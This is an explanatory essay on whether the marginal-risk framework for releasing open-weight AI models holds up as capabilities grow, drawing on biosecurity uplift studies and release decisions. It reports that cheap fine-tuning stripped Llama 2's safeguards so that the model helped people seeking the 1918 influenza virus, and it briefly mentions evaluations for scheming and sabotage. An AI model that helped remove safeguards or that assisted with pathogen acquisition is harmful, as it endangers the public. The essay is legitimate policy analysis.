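# Does the marginal-risk framework for open AI models hold up as models improve?

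## What is the marginal-risk framework, and what did it find in 2024?

The marginal-risk framework is a method for judging whether releasing AI models openly adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to base a contentious debate on firmer evidence. Critics object that findings about current models are weak evidence about more capable future ones. Defenders reply that the method isn't tied to any particular model, so anyone can apply it again to each release.

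### Open and closed models

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned during training. A model is open if the public can download its weights. Meta's language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion were prominent examples when the paper appeared. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the developer keeps the weights and gives users access only through a service it can monitor or withdraw.

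Dividing models into open and closed is a simplification. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of release options, from Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, which was released with its weights, code and training data and without restrictions on use. The paper classes a model as open if its weights are published, because the developer can then no longer control what others do with it.

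That loss of control is permanent. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the files quickly leaked. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing a model, but users keep their copies and can pass them on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. People who hold the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. If they run it on their own computers, the developer sees none of this. Much of the appeal of open models comes from the same properties. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study its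 inner workings directly.

In early 2024 the US government was gathering evidence on how to treat such releases. An executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the consultation on 21 February 2024. In its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked, among other things, how the security risks of open models compare with those of closed models and of other software and information sources. Kapoor and colleagues published their paper six days after the consultation opened.

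### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the difference that a release makes:

marginal risk = R(release) − R(baseline)

R(release) is the risk of a particular harm once the model is out, and R(baseline) is the risk of that harm in the situation the analyst uses for comparison. The 2024 paper has no formula. It describes marginal risk as the additional risk society bears because of open models, relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". The subtraction follows the wording of a later paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline.

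An analyst can quantify R with the model of expected harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). For each route of attack, expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. The added harm is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm at the baseline, summed over all routes.

Suppose fraudsters send 100,000 deceptive emails a year and, after a new open model is released, one in 500 succeeds, leaving 200 victims. How many of those victims count towards the model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is what the fraudsters could have used without the model.

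| What fraudsters could use without the new model | Victims a year | Marginal risk of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 100 | 100 |
| Web search and closed models | 160 | 40 |
| Web search, closed models and existing open models | 190 | 10 |

Every row has the same new model and the same total of 200 victims. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls that total the absolute risk and notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. The word "marginal" does not mean "small" here. In the last row the marginal risk is low, but fraud is twice as common as it would be if criminals had nothing better than web search.

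Kapoor and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open and allow hypothetical ones. They insist, however, that a comparison with closed models examine how well those models' safeguards work, since users often find ways around them. NTIA later chose a stricter test. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds each of the risks posed by closed models, by other technologies such as search engines, and by open models already in circulation. On that definition, only the last ten victims in the invented case would count as marginal.

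A baseline can also be fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, or moving, so that it includes each new model as it appears. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar distinction between a "pre-AI" baseline, without modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which of the two they use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judges the marginal risk of gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to be small, based partly on what the model could do in absolute terms and partly on how it compared with open models that people could already download.

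### The six steps

The framework adapts threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts set out who might attack a system and how. Analysts apply its six steps to one misuse vector (a specific way of doing harm with a model) at a time.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse vector, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that would be and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
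2. Existing risk. The analyst establishes how much of this harm occurs without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed.
3. Existing defences. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as a ban on distributing certain images. The analyst asks how well they already work.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Only now does the analyst ask what open models add. They may merely duplicate an existing risk, as when a language model repeats biological information that is on Wikipedia. They may add a risk that current defences already handle, since an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Or they may create a new danger, or so much of an old one that the defences fail.
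5. Ease of defence. Defences can improve in response to a new risk, sometimes with the help of open models themselves, so the analyst estimates how hard that would be.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, including forecasts of how capable models will become, how cheap they will be to run, and how quickly attackers will adapt.

The order matters because an analyst needs to know the existing risk and existing defences before working out how much risk a model adds. Even if a model can write a convincing phishing email, the number of additional people who will lose money also depends on how many such emails criminals already send and how many get through the filters. The authors present the steps as a way to assess risk, and say that they are not a complete guide to release decisions.

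### A worked example: sexual images made without consent

In what they call preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two misuse vectors. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a high marginal risk for digitally altering pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent.

The threat comes mostly from individuals and from groups that organise on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. They target people they know as well as public figures. Before open models, people had long used Photoshop to make sexualised images of others, and face-swapping tools had become popular over the preceding decade. One Telegram bot that relied on such older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Such images cause psychological harm, and some perpetrators have also used them to extort money from their victims.

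Existing defences did little to stop people from making the images. The software ran on ordinary consumer devices and had spread widely. Some open-source communities tried to discourage abuse, but determined users could find the tools elsewhere. Distribution was easier to tackle, because social media platforms could take steps to limit the images' spread and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known images across several platforms.

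The paper found that open models had made matters worse compared with both Photoshop and closed models. Photoshop takes skill, but once someone has fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person and shared it, people with no expertise can use it to produce pictures. Developers of closed models can enforce guardrails against such requests, but users of open models easily get around them. Two months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had also judged that safeguards on closed models work relatively well in this area. There was direct evidence of harm too, as people had used open models to make vast numbers of these images over the previous two years, and the paper cites several incidents.

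The authors thought better defences would be hard to build. Many prominent image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so they did not think it feasible to keep the models themselves out of circulation. They thought it feasible and warranted to crack down on the images and on models tailored for this kind of abuse. Several legislatures were considering penalties, but the authors were unsure how well these would work when people can share images through anonymous or encrypted channels. In the framework's step on uncertainty and assumptions, they noted that models already released would remain open to misuse even if future ones had robust safeguards, and that abusers could move to smaller platforms or the dark web.

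The paper concludes that open models "pose considerable marginal risk at present" for this vector, so the framework does not always favour release. But the conclusion applies to open image models as a group, not to any single release. An analyst who took the generators already in circulation as the baseline, and asked what one more would add, could estimate a much smaller marginal risk from the same facts.

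### The review of seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess earlier research. They identified seven misuse vectors that others had linked to open models, and for each they chose one study that analysed the vector and discussed openness. They found six of the seven studies incomplete.

The gaps were widest at the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, which the reviewers marked four studies as not addressing at all. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing, or sending fraudulent emails tailored to their targets, did not examine whether such emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. A 2023 report by Seger and colleagues warned that open models could help people write malicious software, but did not compare them with closed models or with information on the internet. A 2023 study by Musser showed that language models make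 propaganda cheaper to write, but the reviewers objected that it left out the cost of distribution, which they thought was probably higher than the cost of writing. The fourth was a 2023 study of whether open models could help people obtain pandemic pathogens.

Two more studies provided part of the evidence. One was a 2019 paper on voice-cloning scams. The other, by Lakatos in 2023, found that open models had led to the growth of online services that "undress" people in photographs, but it did not compare open models with closed models or Photoshop.

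Only the study by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered every step. The researchers measured the existing problem and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion and its offshoots, described how users had disabled the watermarks meant to identify such images, and assessed the shortcomings of several possible defences.

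According to the authors, an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. Their results support this distinction, since the study by Lakatos was among the incomplete ones, yet the paper found considerable marginal risk in the same area. The review is also limited as a survey of the evidence. One study per vector is a small sample, and studies could be selected without comparing open models with anything else, so some of the seven fell short of a standard they were not designed to meet.

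### What the authors asked of policymakers

On 27 March 2024, the deadline for comments, 16 of the paper's 25 authors and five other researchers sent a submission to NTIA. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI published the text (Stanford HAI, 2024). The signatories wanted federal agencies to assess marginal risk, fund research on it and consider those assessments in procurement. They argued that NTIA did not yet have enough evidence to make a decisive recommendation on the risks of open models.

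They also wrote that anyone who claims open models pose unique or unprecedented risks must show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. They made exceptions for sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, because the harm was already apparent. They considered concern about other kinds of misuse "warranted" but wanted substantial empirical evidence before the government placed substantive requirements on developers. In practice, this rule favours release when nobody has done the research yet.

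Even for the sexual images, the signatories did not ask the government to restrict the publication of weights. They thought the best place to intervene might be further downstream, and recommended better tracing of how people use models after release. Bommasani and colleagues had already given one reason to doubt that restrictions would help. Proposals to license models that take a lot of computing power to train would miss the image generators responsible for this abuse, which take far less.

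NTIA received 332 comments, and commenters generally agreed that it should analyse marginal risks and benefits. NTIA adopted that approach in its July 2024 report and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they would never be warranted. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

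## Why might a finding about today's models say little about the next ones?

The findings of early 2024 covered models that existed at the time. Critics of open release give three reasons why such findings may soon go out of date. Models may become much more useful to attackers once they pass some threshold. Release is permanent, so people can keep improving a model after its developer has assessed it. And laws and defences take time to develop, so work on them has to start before anyone has proved the danger. Most of the argument has been about biological weapons.

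### Thresholds

In the GovAI-led paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that AI was arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, such as helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought some models "likely to be developed in the near future" might be, and argued that developers should not release those models' weights, at least initially. Their concern about future models is compatible with a finding of low marginal risk in 2023.

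Gradual progress can produce a sudden change. Suppose a harmful task has five independent steps and an attacker must complete them all. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵.

| Success on each step | Success on all five | Success if one step stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 33% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. If a model raises success on each of five steps from 50% to 55%, the overall chance of success rises from 3% to 5%, a change that a small study could easily miss. The same five-point gain from 90% to 95% raises it from 59% to 77%. Low uplift at low per-step success rates is therefore weak evidence about uplift at high ones. As the last column shows, this argument can fail if the model cannot help with one step, perhaps because that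 step requires skilled laboratory work. That step then limits the overall chance of success, however good the model becomes at the other four.

The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an estimate of marginal risk because it compares against a world where nobody releases such models and closed models have good safeguards. Most of the deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, and the figures are only loosely consistent. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require a probability about three times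 as high or a deadlier pandemic.

### The hackathon with two versions of Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tried to study future models by experimenting with a current one. Their paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...*, describes a hackathon at MIT in which 17 people tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, which makes it unlikely to spread.

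Participants questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and could search the web for papers that the models suggested. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had spent about $200 fine-tuning the "Spicy" version to remove those safeguards.

The researchers told participants to make their pretended malice obvious, and 11 of the 17 strictly followed this instruction. The researchers reasoned that even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards would block a blatant request, so Base could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Base almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed to obtain the virus within one to three hours, though one came very close. When the researchers themselves asked Spicy for the missing pieces, it supplied them.

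Gopal and colleagues concluded that sufficiently capable future models would help people cause pandemics unless properly safeguarded, and that releasing the weights makes the safeguards trivial to remove. They thought the models available at the time had arguably not yet crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good. Their experiment supports the point about safeguards much better than the point about capability. It showed that fine-tuning could remove Llama 2's refusals, but the researchers extrapolated the abilities of later models from Llama 2's performance.

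The pathogen study, in which Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk, also had no group that used only the internet. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this a central criticism in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post proposes two minimum tests for any claim that open models add to the risk of biological weapons. First, the model must provide something people cannot easily get elsewhere. Second, the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon, as opposed to, say, the difficulty of growing a pathogen in quantity. The second test corresponds to the step that stays at 10% in the table. On the first test, 1a3orn pointed out that the researchers had used online resources and scientific publications to draw up their checklist of what an attacker needs. Experts could evidently find the information without a model, but the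 hackathon could not show whether novices could too.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that current models, and future ones even more, make complex material quicker to find and easier to understand, which affects what people attempt even if the information was available elsewhere. 1a3orn replied that the experiment then hardly matters, because it did not test the beliefs about future models on which the conclusion rests. 1a3orn also imagines a world in which nobody invented effective web search until 2020. Researchers there could make the same argument about Google, and few people would accept it as grounds for a ban.

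In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, one of the hackathon paper's authors agreed that a search-only group would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one it did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk. The author still stood by the conclusion about future models. Another commenter worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation to which several of the paper's authors belonged. This commenter agreed that none of the papers under discussion showed an increase in risk from current models, but added that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding.

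Little disagreement remained about the models of 2023. One commenter warned opponents of an eventual ban not to make the weakness of current models their "key premise". 1a3orn replied that the post critiqued the evidence for a ban, and that a case against banning future models would be different.

### What the uplift studies measured

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared teams that planned a biological attack with and without help from a language model, a comparison the hackathon lacked. Each of the 12 three-person teams worked on one of four scenarios for seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Four biology experts and four security experts scored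 the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores into one for viability.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. Those with the first model averaged 3.64 and those with the second 2.96, so teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower overall. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

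With only four unassisted teams, the study could detect only a large effect. Its reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so it could not rule out a gain of more than half a point. The skills of the team members seemed to matter more than access to a model. Two extra teams with no substantial background in biology or language models scored just 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. Another extra team, skilled at getting around safeguards, earned the highest score of all, 5.24, but the researchers credited its careful reading of the academic literature. (That plan also skipped the formal review that lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.)

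The models also had their safeguards in place. The first model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The result is therefore weak evidence about an open model with its safeguards removed, even one from the same year.

Kapoor and colleagues read the RAND study and a 2024 OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues as finding that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information might not be the main barrier.

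These null results undermine the claim that the models of 2023 had already made attacks much easier to plan, but they do not refute the claim about future models. Mouton and colleagues said that they had not measured the distance between what models could do and the knowledge an attacker needs, and that the risk could change if models improved. One measurement also cannot show how fast models are approaching a threshold. The distinction between the 2023 models and later ones is easy to lose in a summary. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the RAND team's conclusion as being that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", without mentioning which models.

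By 2025 the evidence looked different. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that the larger version of its open model gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

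Then, on the last day of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey dispute the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing, holds back would-be attackers. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If they are right, the step held at 10% in the table may not remain at 10%.

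None of this repeats the controlled comparison that Mouton and colleagues ran in 2024. Brent and McKelvey offer an argument rather than an experiment, and a model can score close to experts on a test without enabling a novice to do an expert's work. Even so, the results from 2023 models are a poor guide to models that score this well.

### Permanent release

The second objection would apply even if nobody trained a more capable model. Seger and colleagues warned that once a model's weights are released, people with enough expertise and computing power can add harmful capabilities through fine-tuning, so a model that behaved safely in tests before release may not stay safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this problem "capability overhang" in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, because improvements after release can take a system well beyond what its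 initial safety evaluation revealed.

The evidence on how much fine-tuning adds is mixed. Gopal and colleagues spent about $20 training their Spicy model further on virology papers and reported no appreciable improvement. 1a3orn objected that they had published no comparison to show this. If the finding was true, 1a3orn added, it was reassuring, because it would suggest that developers could make open models safer by leaving virology out of the original training. Two years later, OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss before its release by fine-tuning it for harmful uses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this improved the model's performance, especially in biology, though on average it remained below OpenAI's closed model o3. Testing only the released version would therefore have understated what the model could do after further training.

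Developers can test a model with known fine-tuning methods, as OpenAI did, but not with tools that do not exist yet. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, predicts that AI agents will soon answer biology questions by using a range of specialised biological programs. Most of these programs are open-source and lack safeguards. An open model released before these tools mature could later become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights.

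Tse and colleagues accept that comparing a model with a baseline at release does not show how much harm it could cause later. They advise developers to test again after any material change to the model's training, design or use of tools. This works well for changes the developer makes, but not for changes that others make once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for ordinary purposes.

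### Acting before the evidence arrives

The third objection is that preparation can be slow. Mouton and colleagues observed that AI often develops faster than governments can regulate it. Gopal and colleagues noted that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world within weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took over a year. If a dangerous open model is released before regulations and defences are ready, people can use it in the meantime.

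Seger and colleagues therefore called for immediate work on the costs and legal feasibility of different kinds of oversight. They also thought that a model too risky to release at first might become safe later, as society grew more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar case for keeping dangerous weights out of terrorists' hands. They think such controls would give policymakers time to build more durable defences, though they do not expect the controls to work forever.

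Critics of restriction have their best reply here. *Propaganda or Science* traces the biological evidence that Seger and colleagues cite and finds that the most relevant experiment, an earlier study of students using chatbots, also did not include a comparison with web search. The post argues that a chain of citations made the evidence look stronger than it was. It also suggests that Open Philanthropy, the studies' main funder, may have been paying for support for a policy it already favoured. Commenters with experience of such funding disputed this suggestion.

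In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. Commenters pointed out that Seger and colleagues do not recommend banning current models, and that they say in a footnote that they are not claiming existing models are already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but kept the main complaint, that the paper's factual claims are about models that could be indefinitely far off, while its policy proposals are for things to start doing "soon or now".

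The complaint is fair when a policy restricts today's models because of what later ones might do. It is weaker against policies whose burden depends on what a model can do. Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, be liable for catastrophes and required to carry insurance. The law would apply at once, but premiums would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Setting those premiums would still require reliable tests, and the hackathon was not a reliable test.

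One participant in the thread argued that the study, despite its flaws, justified temporary regulation while researchers developed better evaluations. 1a3orn did not expect temporary regulation ever to happen, because regulators are very averse to risk and some campaigners wanted to tighten limits on AI training over time. A credible promise to push for limits that would loosen over time would have eased this worry.

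## Does running the assessment again for each release answer the objection?

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that the risk would change as models and defences developed, and that as capabilities improve, analysts can use the framework to examine whether releases add to the risk to society. None of the framework's six steps depends on a particular model. On this view, if findings about Llama 2 reveal little about its successors, that is a good reason to assess the successors, but it does not show that the method is wrong.

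The framework also makes room for forecasts in its step on uncertainty and assumptions. For example, the paper's analysis of automated searches for software flaws rates the marginal risk as low, on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders will not change dramatically as models improve. Because this assumption is stated, readers can tell when to reconsider the rating. The paper also accepts speculative threats as a subject of research, provided that researchers explain why the resulting evidence would generalise.

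One co-author described the paper's purpose more narrowly. On the day the paper came out, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences as open source, published a post titled *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*. Its writer, evidently Stefano Maffulli, the only co-author from that organisation, hoped for a debate "grounded in science and today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". Analysts who took this literally would leave out the forecasts, and the critics' objection would then apply in full.

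### What a new assessment can catch

Repeating the assessment works best against the worry about thresholds, because tests of a new model can reveal a sudden dangerous capability whatever its predecessors' results were. But the tests have to happen before release, and they reveal little about the model after that. Developers have also found it hard to build forecasts into their testing. According to Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once tested for a fixed safety margin between its current closed Claude models and dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 it switched to informal estimates of future progress because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

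Assessing a model again helps much less once its weights are public. Tse and colleagues advise developers to suspend a release if the model crosses a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome. If nobody discovers this until after release, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures in the wider ecosystem. The assessment before release therefore has to cover the versions of the model that other people might later make.

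A new assessment also gives governments little time to prepare. In July 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring the risks of open models and preparing to act, instead of restricting the models immediately. That approach deals with this problem better than the framework does, because officials who follow the trend can start work before a dangerous release is imminent.

This assumes that someone does the assessment. The 2024 paper recommends that researchers study marginal risk, but it mainly advises developers to be open about their safety practices. It does not propose requiring anyone to complete the six steps before publishing a model's weights. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear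 how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

Some opponents of restrictions would accept a duty to assess. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on solid evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also suggests that governments could, if necessary, require developers of the most advanced models to obtain independent evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decisions. Such a rule would make repeated assessment a much stronger reply to the objection. Without one, a developer can publish the weights first and leave outsiders to assess a model that can no longer be withdrawn.

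Some problems would remain even if every developer complied. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. The framework covers known kinds of misuse, so it misses dangers nobody has thought of, which become a bigger concern as models gain new abilities. The paper also excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. Finally, the framework can identify where people need to cooperate, but it can't make them do so. To reduce sexual images made without consent, for example, developers of open models would have to work with social media platforms and model-sharing sites such as Civitai.

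### How small increases add up

Repeating the assessment for each release can also allow risk to build up. Suppose the risk from some kind of misuse is 20 points on an invented scale, and a rule allows any open release that adds no more than 5 points to the risk from the open models already available. If developers then release ten models in succession, each adding 3 points, the rule allows every release and the risk rises to 50 points.

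| Release | Added since the previous release | Added since the start | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 2nd | 3 | 6 | 26 |
| 7th | 3 | 21 | 41 |
| 10th | 3 | 30 | 50 |

Every release passes, yet the total rises by 30 points. If the rule instead measured the 5 points from a fixed starting level, the second release would fail. An absolute limit of 40 points would stop the seventh release.

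A moving baseline also gives developers a reason to take smaller steps. A single release that added 6 points would break the rule, but the developer could reach the same level with two releases of 3 points each. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes this criticism of AI companies in general, and adds that the number of companies matters. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The author suggests that limiting the rate of increase would make more sense than limiting each step, but had not seen anyone propose it.

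A commenter under the post showed that the risk added by the last developer can look small when the total risk is enormous. In the example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first such system is not safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second developer raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.3%. The third developer's marginal risk is less than 3 percentage points, although any one of the three would be intolerable alone. The example is about AI takeover, but the same arithmetic applies to any harm that one source alone can cause.

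Several groups have warned about this kind of accumulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, calls it "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that small increases in risk across successive open releases can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable. They also cite that report for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

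A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it can block a release that adds no risk. Suppose an eleventh developer has a model that is exactly as dangerous as the tenth and would let people do nothing they can't already do. Total risk will be 50 points whether or not the developer releases the model. But that is 30 points above the starting level, so a rule that allows an increase of only 5 points from that level would block the release. Withholding the model would protect nobody and deprive users of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company may be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its competitors take fewer precautions, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

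A moving baseline, which compares each new model with what is already available at its release, shows more accurately than a fixed baseline what withholding that model would achieve. But it is a poor way to judge whether the combined risk from all open models has become too high. Someone has to track the total risk to judge that, and a developer releasing one more model has little reason to do so.

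### Two release decisions

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss in August 2025 came close to what the reply requires. Before release, the company's researchers fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Because OpenAI could not meaningfully intervene after release, the researchers gave more weight to what the model would add to existing technology than the company had in earlier releases.

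In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, though its lead was often small. On tests by SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most biology tests, an existing open model already performed at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without browsing. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

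The comparison with o3 also helped check absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was less capable than o3 overall, it was probably below the threshold too.

The comparison with open models was less reliable. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so its baseline was out of date before gpt-oss was released. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the tests did not measure how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

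The researchers judged the marginal risk to be small but called their results noisy. They also warned developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise push capabilities to high or critical levels without a clear jump in any one release. They wrote that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

The AI company Thinking Machines faced a similar decision a year later with two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026), the company explains that neither was among the most capable models available, so it focused on whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It ran its own tests, studied what fine-tuning could bring out and gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in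 hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, a kind of risk that the 2024 framework leaves out.

Both models performed similarly to other open models on the company's own safety tests, and the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. However, it called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". A model can increase harm by making an existing capability easier to use, so the company also considered how accessible and customisable Inkling was, and its ability to handle images and audio as well as text. It also argued that a model too risky to release now might become safe to release once defences improve. In that case, repeating the assessment would favour openness.

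The two companies followed much of the framework, and both findings may well be right. But OpenAI compared its model with the open models of mid-2025, and Thinking Machines compared its models with those of mid-2026. Neither company measured how much the risk from open models as a whole had risen between those dates.

Tse and colleagues try to combine both kinds of comparison. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. The baseline for this part of their scheme moves, so as closed models improved, an open model of a given ability would qualify for lighter checks without becoming any safer. Their red lines partly make up for this, and they also tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They describe how the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped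 write the framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Competitors as the baseline

Large AI companies apply similar reasoning to their own safeguards. GovAI found in October 2025 that at least six of 13 published safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a company might relax its safeguards because a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The rival's model could easily be an open one, and Microsoft's February 2025 policy explicitly included open models in its baseline.

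There is a good case for comparing models in this way, because safeguards take time and money and achieve little if an attacker can use another model instead. The argument is especially convincing for measures against the theft of a model's weights, because these measures matter less if equally capable weights are already free to download. GovAI notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to compare their security risks with those of open models.

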